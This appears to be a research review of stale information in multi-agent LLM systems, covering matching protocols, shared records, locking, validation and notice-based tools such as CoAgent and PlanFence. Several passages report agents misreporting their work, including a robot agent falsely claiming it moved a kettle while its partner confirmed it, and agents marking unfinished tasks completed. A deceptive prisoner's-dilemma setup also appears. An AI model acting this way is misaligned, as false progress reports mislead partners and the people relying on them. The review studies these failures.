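| 1 | Kyle, Dorothy and Rachel propose to Timothy, and Henry proposes to Richard |
| 2 | Timothy accepts Rachel, and Richard accepts Henry |
| 3 | Kyle and Dorothy read that Timothy is taken, and each tells the other that it is free |
| 4 | Dorothy proposes to Kyle, and Kyle waits because "Dorothy" comes before "Kyle" |
| 5 | Kyle accepts |
| Final answer | Kyle and Dorothy name each other |

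In the real run, Kyle and Dorothy exchanged no messages after round 2. With the procedure, they exchange six, two in each of the last three rounds. Only four are needed: the two announcements in round 3, the proposal, and the acceptance. In round 3, Kyle also writes "free" to Henry, and Dorothy writes it to Rachel, because neither has heard yet that those neighbors have paired. The procedure therefore adds at most eight messages from these two agents. It adds no model calls, since an AgentsNet agent writes all its messages for a round in a single reply.

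The binding rule prevents "paired" messages from becoming outdated, so once Timothy has reported a pairing, its neighbors can rely on that report until the end. A "free" message can still become outdated. In round 5, for example, Dorothy writes "free" to Kyle while Kyle is accepting Dorothy's proposal, so the message is outdated when it arrives. This does no harm because no agent acts on the message.

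These rules don't guarantee a maximal matching in five rounds. Suppose eight agents stand in a line in alphabetical order. In round 1, every agent except the last proposes to the next one. Only the last agent is allowed to accept, so one pair forms. Rounds 4 and 5 add one more pair, and four agents remain single. Better rules exist. The ordinary pairing program in Rachmut and colleagues' study solved every network, although it had more time.

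### Can agents follow a fixed rule?

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) provides some evidence that they can, from a different task. It uses the dining philosophers problem, a classic computing puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock.

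In the main experiment, all agents acted at the same time. The researchers let Gemini 2.5 Flash agents exchange different numbers of messages before each action:

| Rounds of messages before each action | Runs that deadlocked | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 30 |
| 1 | 86.7% | 30 |
| 3 | 0.0% | 20 |
| 5 | 5.0% | 20 |

A single round made no clear difference. One likely reason is that all agents write at once, so each describes its plan before reading anyone else's. With three rounds, agents can respond to one another's plans and see the responses. The results for three and five rounds differed by one deadlocked run.

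A fixed rule worked as well as three rounds of conversation. The researchers told even-numbered agents to pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to start with the left. The agents exchanged no messages, and none of the 20 runs deadlocked. The three-round version needed about four to five times as many model calls as the baseline.

Both results support parts of the repaired procedure, which has a fixed rule for who proposes and gives agents a chance to respond. But in the three-round version, agents followed through on their stated intentions only 76.2 percent of the time, and binding acceptance would require them to be much more reliable.

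### When is a question worth its cost?

An agent should ask if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the fact has changed since the partner's message, *L* is the loss that asking would avoid if it has, and *c* is the cost of asking, including any delay.

Suppose Dorothy's situation has a 20 percent chance of changing in each round. The chance that it stays the same for three rounds is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 percent, so the chance that it has changed is 48.8 percent.

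| Rounds since the message | Chance that the fact has changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 59.0% |
| 5 | 67.2% |

If the avoidable loss is four times the loss from asking a question, the agent should ask once *p* exceeds 25 percent, which happens after two rounds. If it is fifty times the loss from asking, the threshold is 2 percent. Kyle's situation resembled the second case, because AgentsNet didn't penalize messages and one missed pair was enough to fail the whole run.

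The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The chance of a change is the same in every round and doesn't depend on what happened before.
- The fact doesn't change back. If a changed fact also had a 10 percent chance per round of reverting, the figure after three rounds would be 43.8 percent.
- The partner knows about the change and replies truthfully and in time.
- The agent that asked acts on the reply.

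If only half of all questions lead to a better action, the expected benefit of asking is half what it would be if all of them did. In Ada and Ben's case, if Ben took the client by phone, asking his agent helps if the agent opens the calendar before answering, but not if it answers from memory.

The agent also needs an estimate of *p*, and the evidence on stale information suggests that models are poor at judging this on their own. A developer could estimate it from old logs and put it in the instructions. That would also give a value to the kind of threshold that İnan and colleagues recommend, since the rule is to ask when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. However, their threshold concerns uncertainty about a partner's intent, and they don't say how to set it.

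Timing also matters, because the answer to an early question can go out of date and a late question may get no answer. Kyle's last useful chance to ask was round 4, when it could have written "I'm free. If you are too, let's name each other," and Dorothy could have agreed in round 5.

### Answers expire too

Suppose Ada's agent asks at 13:55 whether Ben is still free on Thursday, and Ben's agent checks the calendar and says yes at 13:56. Ben accepts the client at 13:58, and Ada's agent books the room at 14:00. Asking again has shortened the period in which a change can do damage from five hours to four minutes, but hasn't eliminated that period.

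To remove it, the partner has to stop the fact from changing until the action is complete. Ben's agent could hold the slot and write "Ben is free, and I'm holding the time until 14:15." The repaired procedure freezes each agent's status in a similar way. Agents report their status in round 3, and no new pair can form until they answer proposals in round 5. An agent that says "free" in round 3 is therefore still free when its neighbors choose whom to propose to. Without this freeze, Kyle could tell Dorothy it was free and accept an offer from Henry in the same round.

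Ben might lose the client while the slot is frozen. Freezing also works only if Ben's agent can stop him from making other plans. A promise in a chat message doesn't do that unless the agent also blocks the time in the calendar.

### Why confirmations can go on forever

A cautious agent might ask for confirmation that its confirmation arrived. Computer scientists study this problem through a story about two generals who will win only if they attack together, but whose messengers may be captured by the enemy. General A sends "attack at dawn", and General B receives it. A doesn't know that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgment. B doesn't know whether the acknowledgment arrived, so A has to acknowledge it too.

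Each successful acknowledgment adds another level of "A knows that B knows", as *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains, but the generals never reach common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both generals know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses (1990) proved in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that the generals can't coordinate an attack correctly unless it is common knowledge that they are attacking.

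Halpern and Moses also proved that when delivery isn't guaranteed, messages can't create common knowledge that wouldn't have existed without them. *Common knowledge revisited* explains how this rules out a coordinated attack. To see why informally, suppose the generals had a plan that worked with the fewest possible messages. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so that general has to attack either way. The receiver must then attack even if the message is lost. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it used as few as possible.

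This result doesn't apply to AgentsNet because its software delivers every message in the next round, and all agents' instructions say so. When Kyle accepts Dorothy's proposal, Kyle knows that Dorothy will receive the acceptance, Dorothy knows that Kyle knows this, and so on, so they don't need another confirmation.

The rules have a small gap because the instructions only provide for delivery in the next round, and the last round has none. In the vertex cover run, agents read Jeremy's last messages before answering, so a round 5 acceptance should arrive in time. A designer who relies on this should tell the agents that they will receive last-round messages before they answer. Even reliable delivery can't ensure that a model takes a message into account.

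Free-running systems are closer to the generals' situation if a message can wait in a queue with no time limit. Even there, the theorem rules out only guaranteed coordination, which many tasks don't need. Ada's agent can book the room as soon as it reads that Ben's agent is holding the slot until 14:15, without further confirmation from either agent. If the message never arrives, the hold ends and Ben can use the time for something else.

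### Experiments with questions and news

The closest controlled test of asking comes from *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It compared pairs of agents, each with part of the information needed to solve a puzzle, with a single agent that had all of it. Pairs usually scored lower, and pairs of the weakest models scored about half as high as the same model working alone with all the information.

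The researchers tried to reduce this loss by adding four instructions to the prompt. These told agents to base their claims on stated facts, ask their partner for missing facts, combine both sets of information, and recompute the answer before accepting it. They then removed one instruction at a time:

| Instructions in the prompt | Share of the loss recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
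| All four | 38.3% | 24.2–52.4% |
| Without basing claims on stated facts | 27.7% | 12.6–42.8% |
| Without asking the partner | 18.4% | 5.0–31.8% |
| Without combining the information | 36.3% | 22.8–49.8% |
| Without recomputing | 9.9% | −3.5–23.3% |

The instruction to ask seems to have helped, since the recovery fell by about half without it, but the intervals overlap, so how much it helped is uncertain. The facts in these puzzles also never change. Agents needed to ask for facts they had never heard, and that need is easier to recognize than the need to check a fact they think they know. Recomputing seems to have mattered even more, but it can't fix an outdated message, because an agent that recomputes from an old fact gets the old answer.

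The result is still more encouraging than the marginal gain from changing the prompts in CooperBench.

A study of the prisoner's dilemma is closer to the problem of outdated information. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had agents based on Gemma-3-12B play for 30 rounds. The software reversed each chosen action with a probability of 10 percent, so an agent couldn't tell whether the other player's defection was deliberate.

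In one game without messages, one agent returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated for an earlier defection, and then they swapped roles. Each was responding to its partner's last move, although the partner had already changed its behavior. By round 20, both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the end.

In a game with messages, both agents also defected in rounds 16 and 17. But one wrote, "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward," and both cooperated in round 18. Across games between agents that weren't instructed to be kind or deceptive, the chance of returning to cooperation after both had defected was 9 percent without messages and 22 percent with them.

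A message about a partner's current intention can therefore correct a conclusion drawn from its past behavior. Kyle and Dorothy needed this kind of message. The improvement was limited, though, and depended on the agents being honest. Agents told to deceive broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate, while neutral agents broke 1.1 percent.

Asking an agent to think again does not replace asking its partner. Kaesberg (2024) tested this kind of rethinking with Llama 3 models in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, a master's thesis posted online in July 2026. After a group had discussed a question and settled on an answer, each agent decided alone whether to keep the answer or propose a new one, without hearing anything new from the others.

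When agents could see the earlier discussion, they challenged about 10 percent of the answers. On average, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Performance fell in about 3 to 6 percent of cases on two of the four sets of questions and didn't change significantly on the others. The questions had fixed answers, so the test didn't involve outdated facts. But telling Kyle to "double-check your answer" would have had the same weakness, because nothing in Kyle's context showed that Dorothy was free.

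### Confirming a mistake

A reply can also make matters worse if the partner confirms something without checking it. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, found this in simulated household tasks. A robot and a humanoid had to find and move objects in a house, and each could see only part of it. The researchers compared agents that couldn't write to each other with agents whose messages used up a turn and agents that could send messages for free. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

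| Messages | Tasks completed | Messages per task | Planning steps where both chose the same action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 0 | 94% |
| Each uses a turn | 53% | 3.8 | 1.5% |
| Free | 41% | 13.4 | 22% |

Messages greatly reduced duplicated work, but the agents completed fewer tasks with messages than without them. The turns spent on writing can't fully explain this, because agents did even worse when messages didn't use up turns. Two other models also completed fewer tasks when messages used up turns than when they worked without messages.

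Confirmations contributed to some of the failures. In several runs, one agent reported that it had finished a stage, the other confirmed this, and both stopped with the task incomplete. Silent agents given the same tasks kept working and finished the remaining steps. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür don't report how many runs failed this way.

One run with free messages shows how a false report can persist after a correction. The robot claimed that it had moved an electric kettle to the entryway, but it hadn't. Its partner said that it couldn't find the kettle, then confirmed that the move was complete. When the robot admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was, the partner contradicted it and insisted that this stage was over. The pair completed none of the task, while the silent pair completed 83 percent.

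Letting agents send messages without using up a turn also led to repetition. The paper lists "confirmation cascades" among the problems, although the cascades in its appendix are near-identical reports that an agent is blocked. Agents didn't repeat themselves in this way when a message used up a turn. A rule that makes agents repeat their status every round could cause the same problem unless it keeps the messages short and limits them to one per neighbor.

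Confirmation helped in some runs. In one, the robot asked its partner to wait for a status update before starting the second stage, and the partner confirmed that it would. They completed the whole task, while the silent pair completed a third of it. The partner could confirm without checking anything else because the request was about its own next action.

This study is mostly about false messages, not outdated ones. When messages used up turns, about two thirds of the objects that agents named were ones neither agent had seen. Its models are also from 2024, so newer ones may confirm fewer false claims.

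The evidence from successful runs is no clearer. Liu and colleagues describe a Silo-Bench run in which each of ten agents confirmed its understanding with two neighbors before submitting an answer, and all ten were right. They write that failed runs entirely lacked this discipline, but by their own count, agents in nearly all failed runs also did some form of checking. If checking made a difference in the successful run, it must have been because of what the agents checked or how they checked it.

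Repeating an old status without checking it can be worse than saying nothing. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tested this in conversations where a user gave a model a rule and later withdrew or changed it. The researchers then either left the conversation as it was, added a list that still contained the old rule, or added an updated list. They tested seven models in five scenarios each.

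| What the model received | Answers that followed the old rule |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 1 of 35 |
| The conversation and the old list | 26 of 35 |
| The conversation and an updated list | 0 of 35 |

The models almost always followed the change until the old list contradicted it. A partner agent's routine status message could have the same effect if the partner copies it from its own earlier messages. Ben's agent should check the calendar again before it writes "still free on Thursday".

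## Can a shared record keep agents up to date?

A shared record gives agents one place to look up the current facts, so they don't have to rely on whatever a partner last wrote. It helps only if somebody keeps it accurate and agents check it again before they act. An agent that read the record an hour ago still has the old entry in its context, which can mislead it just as an old message can.

### One place to look

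If Ada's agent could open Ben's calendar, it could check it at 13:59, see the client's appointment and choose another time. Ben's agent would enter each change once, without having to remember whom it had told about the slot. The calendar would even include the client Ben accepted by phone, if Ben entered the appointment.

Kyle and Dorothy could have used a board showing every agent's status. But Dorothy's entry would have helped Kyle only if Dorothy had updated it when its plan fell through, and in the real run Dorothy didn't tell Kyle that the plan had fallen through.

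An entry in a shared record can become outdated if it only describes a fact rather than creating it. A reservation in a booking system makes the room taken, so the entry can't lag behind the fact. "Task 4: in progress" only describes what an agent is doing, and it stays on the list until somebody edits it. Designers can avoid some outdated entries by having agents act through the record. On a pairing board, for example, two agents could become a pair by both signing the same line, and the software could refuse a third signature.

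### The task list in Claude Code

Claude Code's agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default, use both kinds of entry. A lead session creates tasks, and each task is pending, in progress or completed. According to Anthropic's documentation, agents claim tasks themselves or get them from the lead. The software locks a file during each claim so that two agents can't take the same task at once. Agents can't claim a task until all the tasks it depends on are complete.

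An agent gets a task by recording a claim to it. A completion mark only reports work the agent has already done, so the agent can forget to add it. The documentation lists this as a known limitation ("Task status can lag") and advises users to check whether the work is done, then update the status or have the lead remind the agent.

Marking unfinished work as completed is more dangerous than failing to mark finished work, which mostly causes delay. The software unblocks the next task, and another agent builds on work that isn't done. Developers can add a script that runs when an agent tries to mark a task completed and refuses the change if, say, the tests fail. Another script can run when an agent is about to go idle and send it back to work. This script could also ask the agent whether its task status is right.

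Messages in these teams remain private. Each agent has a mailbox file, and a sender has to write to each recipient separately to reach everyone. An agent that reports a change to three of its four teammates leaves the fourth with the old version. The software reports a message as sent once the message is in the recipient's mailbox, even if the recipient hasn't read it.

The project's files are a shared record too, because teammates don't get separate working copies. Anthropic therefore recommends giving each teammate its own set of files to edit. That prevents overwriting, but an agent can still rely on what it read in a teammate's file after the teammate has changed it.

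### Would a group chat be enough?

A group channel would let a sender correct everyone with one message. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a scheduling benchmark that could test this. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 slots, and five meetings arrive one after another. Each meeting involves three agents, who must enter it in the same slot. The software supports private messages, a channel for the meeting's participants and a channel for all five agents.

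The paper doesn't compare the three. According to its appendix, the runs in the main results table used private messages, so CalBench doesn't yet show whether a group channel would help.

It doesn't measure outdated statements about availability either, and its rules mostly prevent them within a round. Participants can't change their calendars while they discuss a meeting, so what they say about their own free slots stays true until they submit their decisions. These statements can become outdated in later rounds. Each agent keeps its conversation history for the whole game, so "slot 5 is free" from the first meeting is still in its partners' contexts after the second meeting has filled slot 5. Nobody has counted how often agents relied on such a statement.

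An audit of 504 earlier games, with 36,858 messages, includes three categories that come close:

| Category | Count | Why it isn't a count of outdated messages |
|---|---|---|
| Availability gossip: an agent passes on another agent's availability | 6,971 | A word search found these, and the information may have been current |
| Unilateral displacement: an agent moves an agreed meeting without asking the others | 74 | It doesn't show whether anyone relied on the old time |
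| Cascading failure: the same meeting causes errors in several rounds | 21 | The first error can have any cause |

Gossip deserves attention because secondhand availability has had more time to change, and the agent it concerns may not know who needs a correction.

Zou and colleagues also tested ordinary programs on the same tasks. In the most open program, one participant asks the others for the cost of using every slot, adds up the answers and picks the slot with the lowest total. This program scheduled every meeting, while the language models scheduled between 77 and 93 percent. It gets fresh information for each meeting, so it never relies on an old answer. But it also adds without mistakes and reveals far more of each calendar than most people would want, so its advantage can't come from fresh information alone.

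### A current record and an old copy

An agent with an old copy can catch up by reading the record again or through a change notice. The two methods differ in cost and in how they fail:

| | Reading again before acting | Change notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it? | The agent, or a rule in the harness | The software |
| What must the software track? | Nothing | Which agents have read which entries |
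| What does the cost depend on? | The number of actions | The number of changes and of agents that read the entry |
| What can still go wrong? | The entry changes after the second reading | The notice arrives too late, or the agent misjudges it |

If the agent decides when to reread the record, it still has to notice that its information may be outdated. A harness rule such as "read the calendar before every booking" avoids this problem.

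Whether notifying agents of changes takes less work than having them reread the record depends on how often the record changes and how often they use it. Suppose eight agents have read Ben's calendar, it changes 12 times in a day, and each agent makes one booking that day. Notices about every change would mean 96 messages, mostly about slots the agents don't need, while rereading takes eight lookups. For a project's coding rules, which change once a month and affect hundreds of actions a day, sending a notice takes much less work than rereading the rules before each action. Software can also reduce the number of notices by tracking single slots instead of whole calendars.

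### Are coordination failures really concurrency errors?

Programmers call it a concurrency error when several processes use the same data at once and the result is wrong because of the order in which their steps happened to fall. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML with the subtitle "Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control", argue that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are errors of this kind. They describe four hazards:

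- **Stale read:** One agent reads a settings file and writes code to match. Meanwhile, another agent changes the settings.
- **Lost update:** Two agents read the same version of a file and edit different parts. The second to save overwrites the first one's edit.
- **Stale correction:** One agent sends everyone a plan, and a second agent corrects it. A third agent has started on the original plan before the correction arrives.
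- **Action-message desynchronization:** An agent acts on a message about the state of a game world after another agent has changed that world.

The stale correction is the closest to this report's subject. If the original plan had been sound, the third agent was acting on an outdated message rather than a false one. The second agent reported the change as it should have, but the report arrived too late, so a rule requiring agents to report changes wouldn't have been enough. Either the third agent would have had to wait for confirmation before acting, or the software would have had to interrupt it.

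Yang and colleagues also argue that slow reasoning makes these hazards worse. A tool call often takes milliseconds, while a model may think for seconds or minutes between reading a value and using it. To see how much this matters, assume that changes to a record arrive at random at an average rate *λ*. The chance of at least one change during a period *T* is

P(change) = 1 − e^(−*λT*)

If Ben's calendar changes once an hour on average, a script that reads it and books 50 milliseconds later has about a 1 in 72,000 chance of missing a change. An agent that thinks for three minutes before booking has about a 1 in 20 chance. Reasoning time is therefore a serious problem for an agent that reads the record just before acting. It matters much less in dialogue, where the delay between a message and the action based on it can be far longer. Ada's agent acted five hours after the message, so thinking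 faster would hardly have helped.

The paper answers four opposing views. One is that capable models will settle conflicts by talking. Yang and colleagues reply that conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model, and that negotiation is costly and hard to audit. They offer no measurements for this. Another view is that existing database methods are enough. The paper responds that agents are unpredictable and that their work is much more expensive to repeat.

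A third view is that copies of a record only need to agree eventually. Eventual agreement doesn't help an agent that acts before it happens, and the copies can agree on something that breaks a rule. Finally, some argue that software branches, automated tests and similar tools already cover the problem. Yang and colleagues consider these tools a good start but want versions that agents can use reliably.

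The paper's evidence for its main claim is weaker than its argument. Its table of "concurrency-attributable" failures consists of the Silo-Bench and MAST percentages, but the data in Silo-Bench never change during a run, and the largest failure mode in the MAST group can occur with a single agent. The paper assigns each percentage a concurrency cause without re-examining the transcripts.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, built a detector for cases where one agent reads a shared value and another changes it before the first finishes its work. The detector found no such cases in 600 MAST transcripts, which puts the rate below about 0.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. However, few of these transcripts contained the kind of shared data that the error requires.

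However, Khan could check only 600 of the 1,242 available transcripts, because the software couldn't convert the rest into a list of reads and writes. Most of the excluded transcripts came from systems that coordinate by messages or through outside services. The result is therefore strong evidence that stale reads were not a major cause in those 600, but it provides little evidence about outdated messages.

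In six scenarios modeled on public examples for developers, Khan found the error in 90 of the 100 sessions in which agents updated a common workspace, and in none of the 500 sessions without one. Many of these cases may have been harmless. In one, an agent read a task description beginning "Plan and execute", which a teammate later changed to "Continue executing".

To find out when an old value matters, Khan gave agents the same context with either the old or the new value. When the agents were assigning priorities, their decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. In a second test, the agent had read an entry before anyone filled it in, so its information was missing rather than outdated. Seeing the completed entry changed a document reviewer's decision in all 43 cases, an engineer's in 18 of 33, and an editor's in none of 100.

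Yang and colleagues cite evidence for a narrower claim, that control over shared data can improve results. In a coding system called CAID, agents with separate copies of the project scored 63.3 percent, compared with 55.5 percent for agents sharing one copy and 57.2 percent for a single agent. They also limit their claim to systems with shared, changing data. Concurrency errors are a real problem in such systems, but the cited figures don't show that they cause most coordination failures, and the paper gives no rate for stale corrections.

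### Locking and validation

Databases have handled simultaneous changes for decades, mainly in two ways. Both are meant to produce a result that the agents could have reached by working one after another, a property database researchers call serializability.

With locking, an agent reserves data before using it. Several agents can hold read locks on the same entry at once. To change the entry, an agent needs a write lock, which it can't get while another agent holds any lock on that entry. Ada's agent would lock Ben's Thursday entry, read it, book the room and release the lock. Ben's agent couldn't add the client until then.

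In strict locking, agents keep their locks until they finish, which can cause a deadlock. If two agents hold read locks on the same slot and both want to change it, each waits forever for the other to release its lock, unless the software stops one agent, undoes its work and lets it start again.

Optimistic validation gives every entry a version number and checks it at the end instead of using locks. Ada's agent might read version 7 of Ben's Thursday, work for three minutes and submit a booking that is valid only for version 7. If the entry is now at version 8, the software rejects the booking and the agent starts over. This works well when conflicts are rare but wastes a lot of work when they are common.

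Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, tried both locking and validation with agents that coordinated through a shared file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and some edited the file without taking a lock. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Validation was simpler and sturdier, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks. The company then had some agents plan the work and others carry it out without coordinating among themselves. This solved most of the problems, although Lin gives no success rates to compare.

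Cursor's agents had to manage the locks themselves. In Khan's experiments the software did it, and the results were much better. The table shows how many sessions with GPT-4o contained a stale read of the kind described above:

| Method | Editing and reviewing | Planning and executing | Sorting tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation | 0% | 0% | 3% |

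The remaining 3 percent occurred because this version of validation checked an agent's information only when the agent wrote to the record. It did not check an agent that read the record and then only answered a question. Kyle's "None" would have gone unchecked, as would a message telling a partner that a slot is free. Khan also built a stricter version that checks these cases.

Locks added almost no cost in two of the tasks, but in ticket sorting they raised it by 62 percent with GPT-4o and 124 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Validation had no clear effect on average costs, though a closer comparison showed about 8 percent more token use in one task. In a separate test with frequent conflicts, the percentage increase in token use was about 1.08 times the percentage of attempts that the software rejected, so agents used about 54 percent more tokens if it rejected half of them.

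### A fault copied before its repair

Validation wastes much more work when a rejection discards a whole task. Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent to avoid this by telling an agent what changed and letting it repair its own work.

Their main example takes place on Kubernetes, software that runs programs on a group of servers. Each service runs from an image, which is a packaged copy of its program. A bad update has put the wrong image on three services, one of them called geo, and a repair agent has to find and fix them all. Meanwhile, a release agent prepares a "canary" for geo, a trial copy that will later receive a small share of live traffic. The canary should use the same image as geo. Without coordination, the run went as follows:

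| Time | Event | Old information left in context |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | The repair agent lists the services and finds three faulty ones | A list without the canary |
| 4.5 s | The release agent reads geo's image | The faulty image |
| 6.1 s | The release agent creates the canary from that image | |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent fixes the three services | |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have ended up with the correct image. No alarm went off, because the canary wasn't running yet and would cause trouble only at the next release.

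The cluster is a shared record here, and it was accurate throughout. The fault came from the release agent's copy of one value and the repair agent's copy of a list. Dividing up the work wouldn't have helped either, because the agents never changed the same service.

Lyu and colleagues write that no stronger model would have acted differently. That seems too strong, because the repair agent's final check listed the canary, and the agent decided it wasn't part of the incident. A more careful agent might have looked at the canary's image.

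### How a notice leads to a repair

CoAgent sits between the agents and their tools. Every tool declares what it reads and changes, so CoAgent can detect that the release agent has read geo's image. When the repair agent changes that image, CoAgent adds a notice containing the service's name and the new value to the release agent's context. Before its next action, the release agent reads the notice and decides whether the change affects its work.

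In the run with CoAgent, the release agent read geo's image again, concluded that only the canary's image was wrong and replaced it with one command. The rest of its work was still valid. The repair was finished 6.4 seconds after geo changed.

If notices go in both directions, the agents could keep revising their work forever. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8, one agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, and the other has to set *y* to half of *x*. Each writes 4. Each then gets a notice that the other's number has changed and writes 2, then 1, and so on. CoAgent prevents this by putting the agents in order at the start and sending notices only from earlier agents to later ones. The first agent sets *x* to 4. The second gets a notice that *x* is 4 and sets *y* to 2. Both agents then stop, with the same result they would have reached by taking turns.

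A notice can't undo something an agent has already done in the wrong order, so each tool also prepares a way to reverse its changes. Some actions, such as sending an email or a payment, can't be reversed, so CoAgent delays them until every agent ranked earlier has finished. If Ada's agent ranked after Ben's, it couldn't send its five invitations until Ben's agent had finished.

### The ten-workload comparison

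Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks, half of them office work and half server maintenance. They took one task in each pair from an existing benchmark and wrote the other so that the two would conflict. Each method had ten trials per pair, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model. A trial passed if the result matched what the agents could have produced one after the other. Speed and token use are relative to running the tasks in sequence:

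| Method | Correct results | Speed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | Reference | 1× | 1× |
| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5× | About 1× |
| Locks | Far more than without coordination | 1.04× | Substantially more |
| Validation with retry | Far more than without coordination | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| CoAgent | About 5% below the reference | 1.4× | 1.15× |

With locks, agents lost nearly all the benefit of working in parallel because they read a lot of data at the start and then blocked one another, with 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Validation was slower than taking turns, with 0.95 rejections per trial. In the canary example, it threw out about 32 seconds of the release agent's work because of one wrong value. That helps explain why validation looks so much worse here than in Khan's main experiments, where conflicts were rarer and a retry repeated less work.

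CoAgent's errors came from agents misjudging whether a notice mattered, which happened in 5 of the 100 trials. The rate per notice could be lower if some trials had several notices. The 5% rate is low compared with the rate of failures to revise beliefs in tests such as STALE, perhaps because a CoAgent notice names the changed item and gives its new value. The researchers expect stronger models to make fewer of these errors but haven't tested any on these pairs.

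The comparison probably overstates CoAgent's advantage somewhat. Every pair was designed to conflict, which is the worst case for locks and validation, and no test used more than two agents. With eight agents, each might receive many irrelevant notices and have more chances to misjudge one.

Applying this method to dialogue would also require software that tracks messages. CoAgent can identify which agents depend on a value because they read it with registered tools. Ada's agent learned about Thursday from Ben's agent and never opened Ben's calendar, so a system that tracks only tool calls would notify Ben's agent of a change but not Ada's. If Ben added the client to his calendar from his phone, outside the software, neither agent would receive a notice.

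## Can software block actions based on outdated agreements?

Software can block an action based on an outdated agreement if it has a record of what the action depends on and can look up the current version. Checking before each action works even if no agent suspects a change. Researchers have built such checks for shared code, stored plans and games. Ordinary conversation is harder to check because chat messages rarely come with version numbers.

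### Making agents read a revised agreement

In *AECP* (2026), Xue, Wang and colleagues replace the free-form messages in a team of coding agents with structured records. A leader agent divides a program into modules and assigns them to three workers. The worker in charge of a module writes a "contract" that lists the module's functions, how to call them and what they return. Other workers can then write code that uses the module before it exists.

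Interfaces can change along the way. The harness handles a change in four steps:

- Each worker registers the functions it depends on.
- When a worker revises a contract, the harness compares the old and new versions and looks up who registered for anything that changed or disappeared.
- It notifies those workers and marks them as outdated.
- A marked worker can't finish its task until it has read the current contract and registered again.

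In one CooperBench run, an agent renamed `edit_file` to `edit_files`. If its partner had registered the function, this rule would have forced the partner to read the new name before finishing, but not to use it. The harness tests whether a module matches its own contract, but Xue and colleagues leave the other workers to adapt their own code. The rule therefore helps much more when an agent hasn't read about a change than when it has read about the change and ignored it.

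Findings that aren't part of an interface get weaker protection. A worker can record, for example, that a function returns nothing for an unknown user, and attach a small test. Once the finding is in circulation, the harness reruns the test only if another worker questions the finding, so a worker still has to suspect a change. On average, workers questioned 0.9 findings per task, and the harness withdrew 0.2 per task.

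### How much of the gain comes from the rule?

Xue and colleagues tested AECP with five models on three benchmarks in which agents build a whole code library from a description. They compared it with a team that had the same plan, workers and tools but exchanged free-form messages. AECP had a 28.2 percent higher average test pass rate and took 16.5 percent less time.

The 28.2 percent gain is relative. The team averaged 0.52 with AECP, which implies about 0.41 with messages. A single agent averaged 0.47, so the team did worse than one agent when it used messages and better when it used AECP. AECP also used 46 percent more tokens than the single agent.

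With Claude Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo, a benchmark of 104 tasks, the harness sent at least one revision notice in 62 percent of tasks. This suggests that agreements often change during programming work, but it doesn't show how often a worker would have made a mistake without the notice.

The paper doesn't test the blocking rule alone, so the 28.2 percent figure reflects the whole protocol. AECP also gives workers placeholder code to build against, rejects modules that don't match their contracts (16 percent of submissions in the NL2Repo runs) and shows workers one another's findings when they open related code. In one experiment, the researchers added contracts as a separate step, and token use fell by 13 percent. But that step also included the placeholders and the check that modules match their contracts, and the researchers report no test scores for it. Comparing AECP with a version that sends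 the notices but lets marked workers finish would show the effect of the block.

### A current requirement and an old plan

An agent that reads the latest version of a fact can still go wrong by following a plan based on an earlier version. Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026) give the example of a shipping order in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*. A planning agent reads version 3 of the requirement and stores a plan to ship the goods. A cancellation then creates version 4, but nobody replaces the plan. Another agent retrieves the latest requirement and the latest plan, which is still based on version 3, and ships the goods anyway.

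If the software only tested whether the agent's copies were up to date, it would find nothing wrong. PlanFence, the system Chen and colleagues built, compares three versions of every input that matters to the action:

- *F*, the version the planner used to make the plan
- *C*, the version the acting agent holds
- *H*, the current version held by its owner, the only agent allowed to change it

PlanFence lets the action go ahead only if *F* = *C* = *H*. With two versions of the requirement, these are the main cases:

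| Plan made from (*F*) | Agent holds (*C*) | Owner has (*H*) | What PlanFence does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Allows the action |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Asks for a new plan |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Fetches version 4 and asks for a new plan |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | Fetches version 4 and asks for a new plan |

The shipping example is in the second row. In the last row, the plan is fine but the agent's own copy is old, so asking for a new plan is just a precaution.

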